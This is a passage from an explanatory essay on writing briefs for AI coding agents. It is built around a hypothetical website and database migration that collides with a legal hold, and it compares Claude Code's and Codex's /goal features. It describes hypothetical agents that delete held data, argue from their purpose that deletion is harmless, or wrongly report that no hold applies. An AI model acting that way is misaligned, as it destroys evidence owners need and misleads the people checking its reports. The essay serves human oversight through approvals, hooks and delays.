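The evidence most directly supports including the end state, since agents in TiGanEval completed far more tasks when the instruction stated every requirement. The evidence for including limits is less direct. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in fewer sessions when the researchers repeated the restriction after compaction, which suggests that a limit works better while the agent can still read it.

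The instruction to check before deletion specifies where and when to check because a reminder alone rarely worked in Kadu and colleagues' clinic test. An explicit instruction to check worked much better in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The recommendation to list assumptions rests on judgement. Singh and colleagues' agents recovered most of their lost success when told what had changed, but none of these experiments tested warning agents about what might change. In the South Canyon handover, the outgoing commander never checked his assumptions, which is a good argument for writing them down.

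The combined brief runs to about 180 words, and a much longer one could do harm. *How to write a good spec for AI agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites research in which models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew. Bercovich, who has built agent tests, prefers short instructions that state the final goal first and leave the method open. He warns that when a task comes with a full page of precise requirements, usually an AI wrote it and nobody checked it, so it can be perfectly specified and still wrong. Priya should therefore cut details of method before she cuts requirements or limits.

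Developers' instruction files often have the opposite balance. Osmani reports that GitHub analysed over 2,500 of them and found that the most effective ones covered six areas: commands, testing, project structure, code style, version control and boundaries. The list doesn't include the reason for the work, although Osmani separately advises users to explain what they need and why.

### What a reasonable agent does with each brief

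With the task-only brief, the agent has no particular reason to look at the legal notices. It copies the data, switches the website over and deletes the old copy on Wednesday. If it sees the hold, it should stop, even without knowing the purpose of the move. But it may report only that it couldn't finish, because it doesn't know that the company is leaving the old host on Friday, when the hosting company will wipe the server and destroy the evidence anyway.

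The agent with the purpose-only brief knows about Friday but is no more likely to find the hold. Even if it finds the hold, its purpose still gives it a reason to delete the old copy. It might argue that nothing would be lost because the new host now has the same records. That could be wrong, because customers keep changing their details on the new host, and the old server may also contain logs that the lawyers need.

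The agent with the combined brief reads the legal notices on Wednesday, finds the hold and recognises that somebody does need the old copy. It leaves the copy alone and finishes the rest of the move. Because it knows why the work has a deadline, it can also work out that closing the old account would break the hold. Extending the contract costs money, so the agent asks Priya and, if she hasn't replied by Thursday, contacts the duty manager.

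In this account, the check and the reserved decision prevent the deletion, while the purpose helps the agent spot the problem with Friday. These are predictions about a sensible agent, and a real one might do worse at any step.

The combined brief can still fail. Suppose the hold says only "preserve all records concerning Marlow Catering", without mentioning the database or the old host. The agent searches the legal notices for both, finds nothing and tells Priya that no hold applies. She has no reason to doubt this, so she approves the deletion. The brief named the right assumption and the right place to look, and it required a person's approval. But the agent didn't realise that Marlow Catering was a customer with records in the database, and Priya didn't catch the mistake because she relied on the agent's report.

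A delay would have been a better safeguard. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests that a migration might count as done when the new system passes its tests and it is still possible to roll back to the old one. Priya could leave deletion out of the three-day job and have someone ask the lawyers a month later. The company would pay for another month of storage and leave personal data on a neglected server for that time, but it could still correct the mistake.

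### Looking after the brief

Before the agent changes anything, Priya should ask it for a backbrief. Osmani recommends starting the agent in read-only mode and having it draft a plan and ask questions until nothing is left to misinterpret. OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests asking Codex, its coding agent, to interview the user and draft the goal.

Priya should add a few "what if" questions, like those on Orvis and colleagues' pocket card, asking what the agent would do if the new host went down on Tuesday or someone asked for the old copy. The benefit comes from her correcting the agent's answers, since making agents plan first didn't help them in TiGanEval. An agent that answers well may still act on stale information. The best model in Chao and colleagues' tests could usually say that a fact was out of date, yet often planned as if it were still true.

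Priya should then save the brief as a file, because compaction summarises the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rereads the main instruction file from disk after compaction, according to *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions* (2025). It reloads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent reads files that trigger them. She could add a line to the main file pointing to the brief, and remove it on Friday so it doesn't become another stale instruction.

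Even if a file survives compaction, the agent may not follow it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need to block an action to use a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. Priya could use a hook to reject any command that deletes data on the old host.

Osmani advises users to update the document whenever a decision changes. The agent can record its progress, but only Priya should change the purpose, limits or reserved decisions. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite its own orders.

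The agent should also reread the brief at milestones. The effect of a general instruction to do so at the start may not last, as Xu and colleagues found with their system prompt. Priya should therefore tie rereading to particular steps, with instructions such as "before switching the website over, read this brief again".

On a large job, an agent may hand part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that does that part and reports back. In Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context window and, as Anthropic explains, returns only a summary and a little metadata. Osmani recommends giving each subagent only the relevant part of the specification, which keeps its instructions short.

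Shortening the brief for a subagent is sensible for tasks but risky for limits. If the main agent tells a subagent to "clear out the old server", the subagent may never learn that Priya wanted to approve any deletion. The main agent should copy the purpose, limits and reserved decisions word for word and shorten only the tasks. It should also tell the subagent to report anything that affects the listed assumptions, because a summary of completed work could easily omit a legal notice. This advice rests on judgement, as none of these guides reports testing how much of a brief reaches a subagent.

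### What the new goal features leave out

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a command called /goal to their coding agents. It sets an objective that the agent keeps pursuing without a new prompt at each step. OpenAI released its version on 30 April, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), and Anthropic released its version on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ.

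The two versions decide differently whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation after each turn and judges the goal met, not yet met, or impossible. It can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* tells users to choose a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate. In Codex, the agent itself must compare the objective with evidence such as files and test results before marking the goal complete.

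| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One measurable end state | Outcome |
| Proof | A stated check | Tests, reports or other evidence |
| Limits | What must not change | What must not get worse, and which files and tools the agent may use |
| Method | Not listed | How to choose the next step after each attempt |
| Stopping early | Optional limit on turns or time | When to report that no good way forward remains; optional budget |

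OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the fuller list. Like a mission order, it fixes the result and the limits and lets the agent choose the next action. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* covers a related feature, in which a separate model grades the work against written criteria so that the agent's own choices don't influence the grade.

Neither company's list includes the reason for the goal, the assumptions behind it or an expiry date. A turn or spending limit controls how long the agent works, but doesn't test whether the work is still useful. When the user resumes an old session, Claude Code also restores an unfinished goal with the same condition and resets the counters. Users can write a purpose into the goal, since Claude Code allows up to 4,000 characters, but nothing in the recommended format prompts them to.

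These omissions matter because the features push an agent to continue. Suppose Priya's goal is "the website runs from the new host and the old copy is gone". The agent finds the hold and rightly declines to delete the old copy. The checking model might classify the goal as impossible and end it, or it might equally return "not yet met" because the old copy still exists. Claude Code would then start another turn with that second verdict as guidance. If the agent never opened the legal notices and deleted the copy, the checking model would have no information about the hold and would record a success.

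Priya could fix this herself if she heard about the hold in time. Codex users can change constraints by sending a message during the run, and Claude Code users can replace the goal. But OpenAI encourages users to treat a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor", and a user who follows that advice may not look until the work is done.

Compaction may be a problem here too. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, May 2026) described a known fault in which long-running goals could lose their continuation prompt after compaction. The suggested workaround was to set several smaller goals in sequence, which would also give Priya a natural point to review each one.

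A better goal for the database would make leaving the old copy alone count as success:

> Every customer account works from the new host and the record counts match. The old copy is intact, unless Priya has approved its deletion in writing after reading that day's legal notices. Show the evidence for both. We're doing this because we leave the old host on Friday. If that changes, or if closing the account would destroy records we must keep, stop and report.
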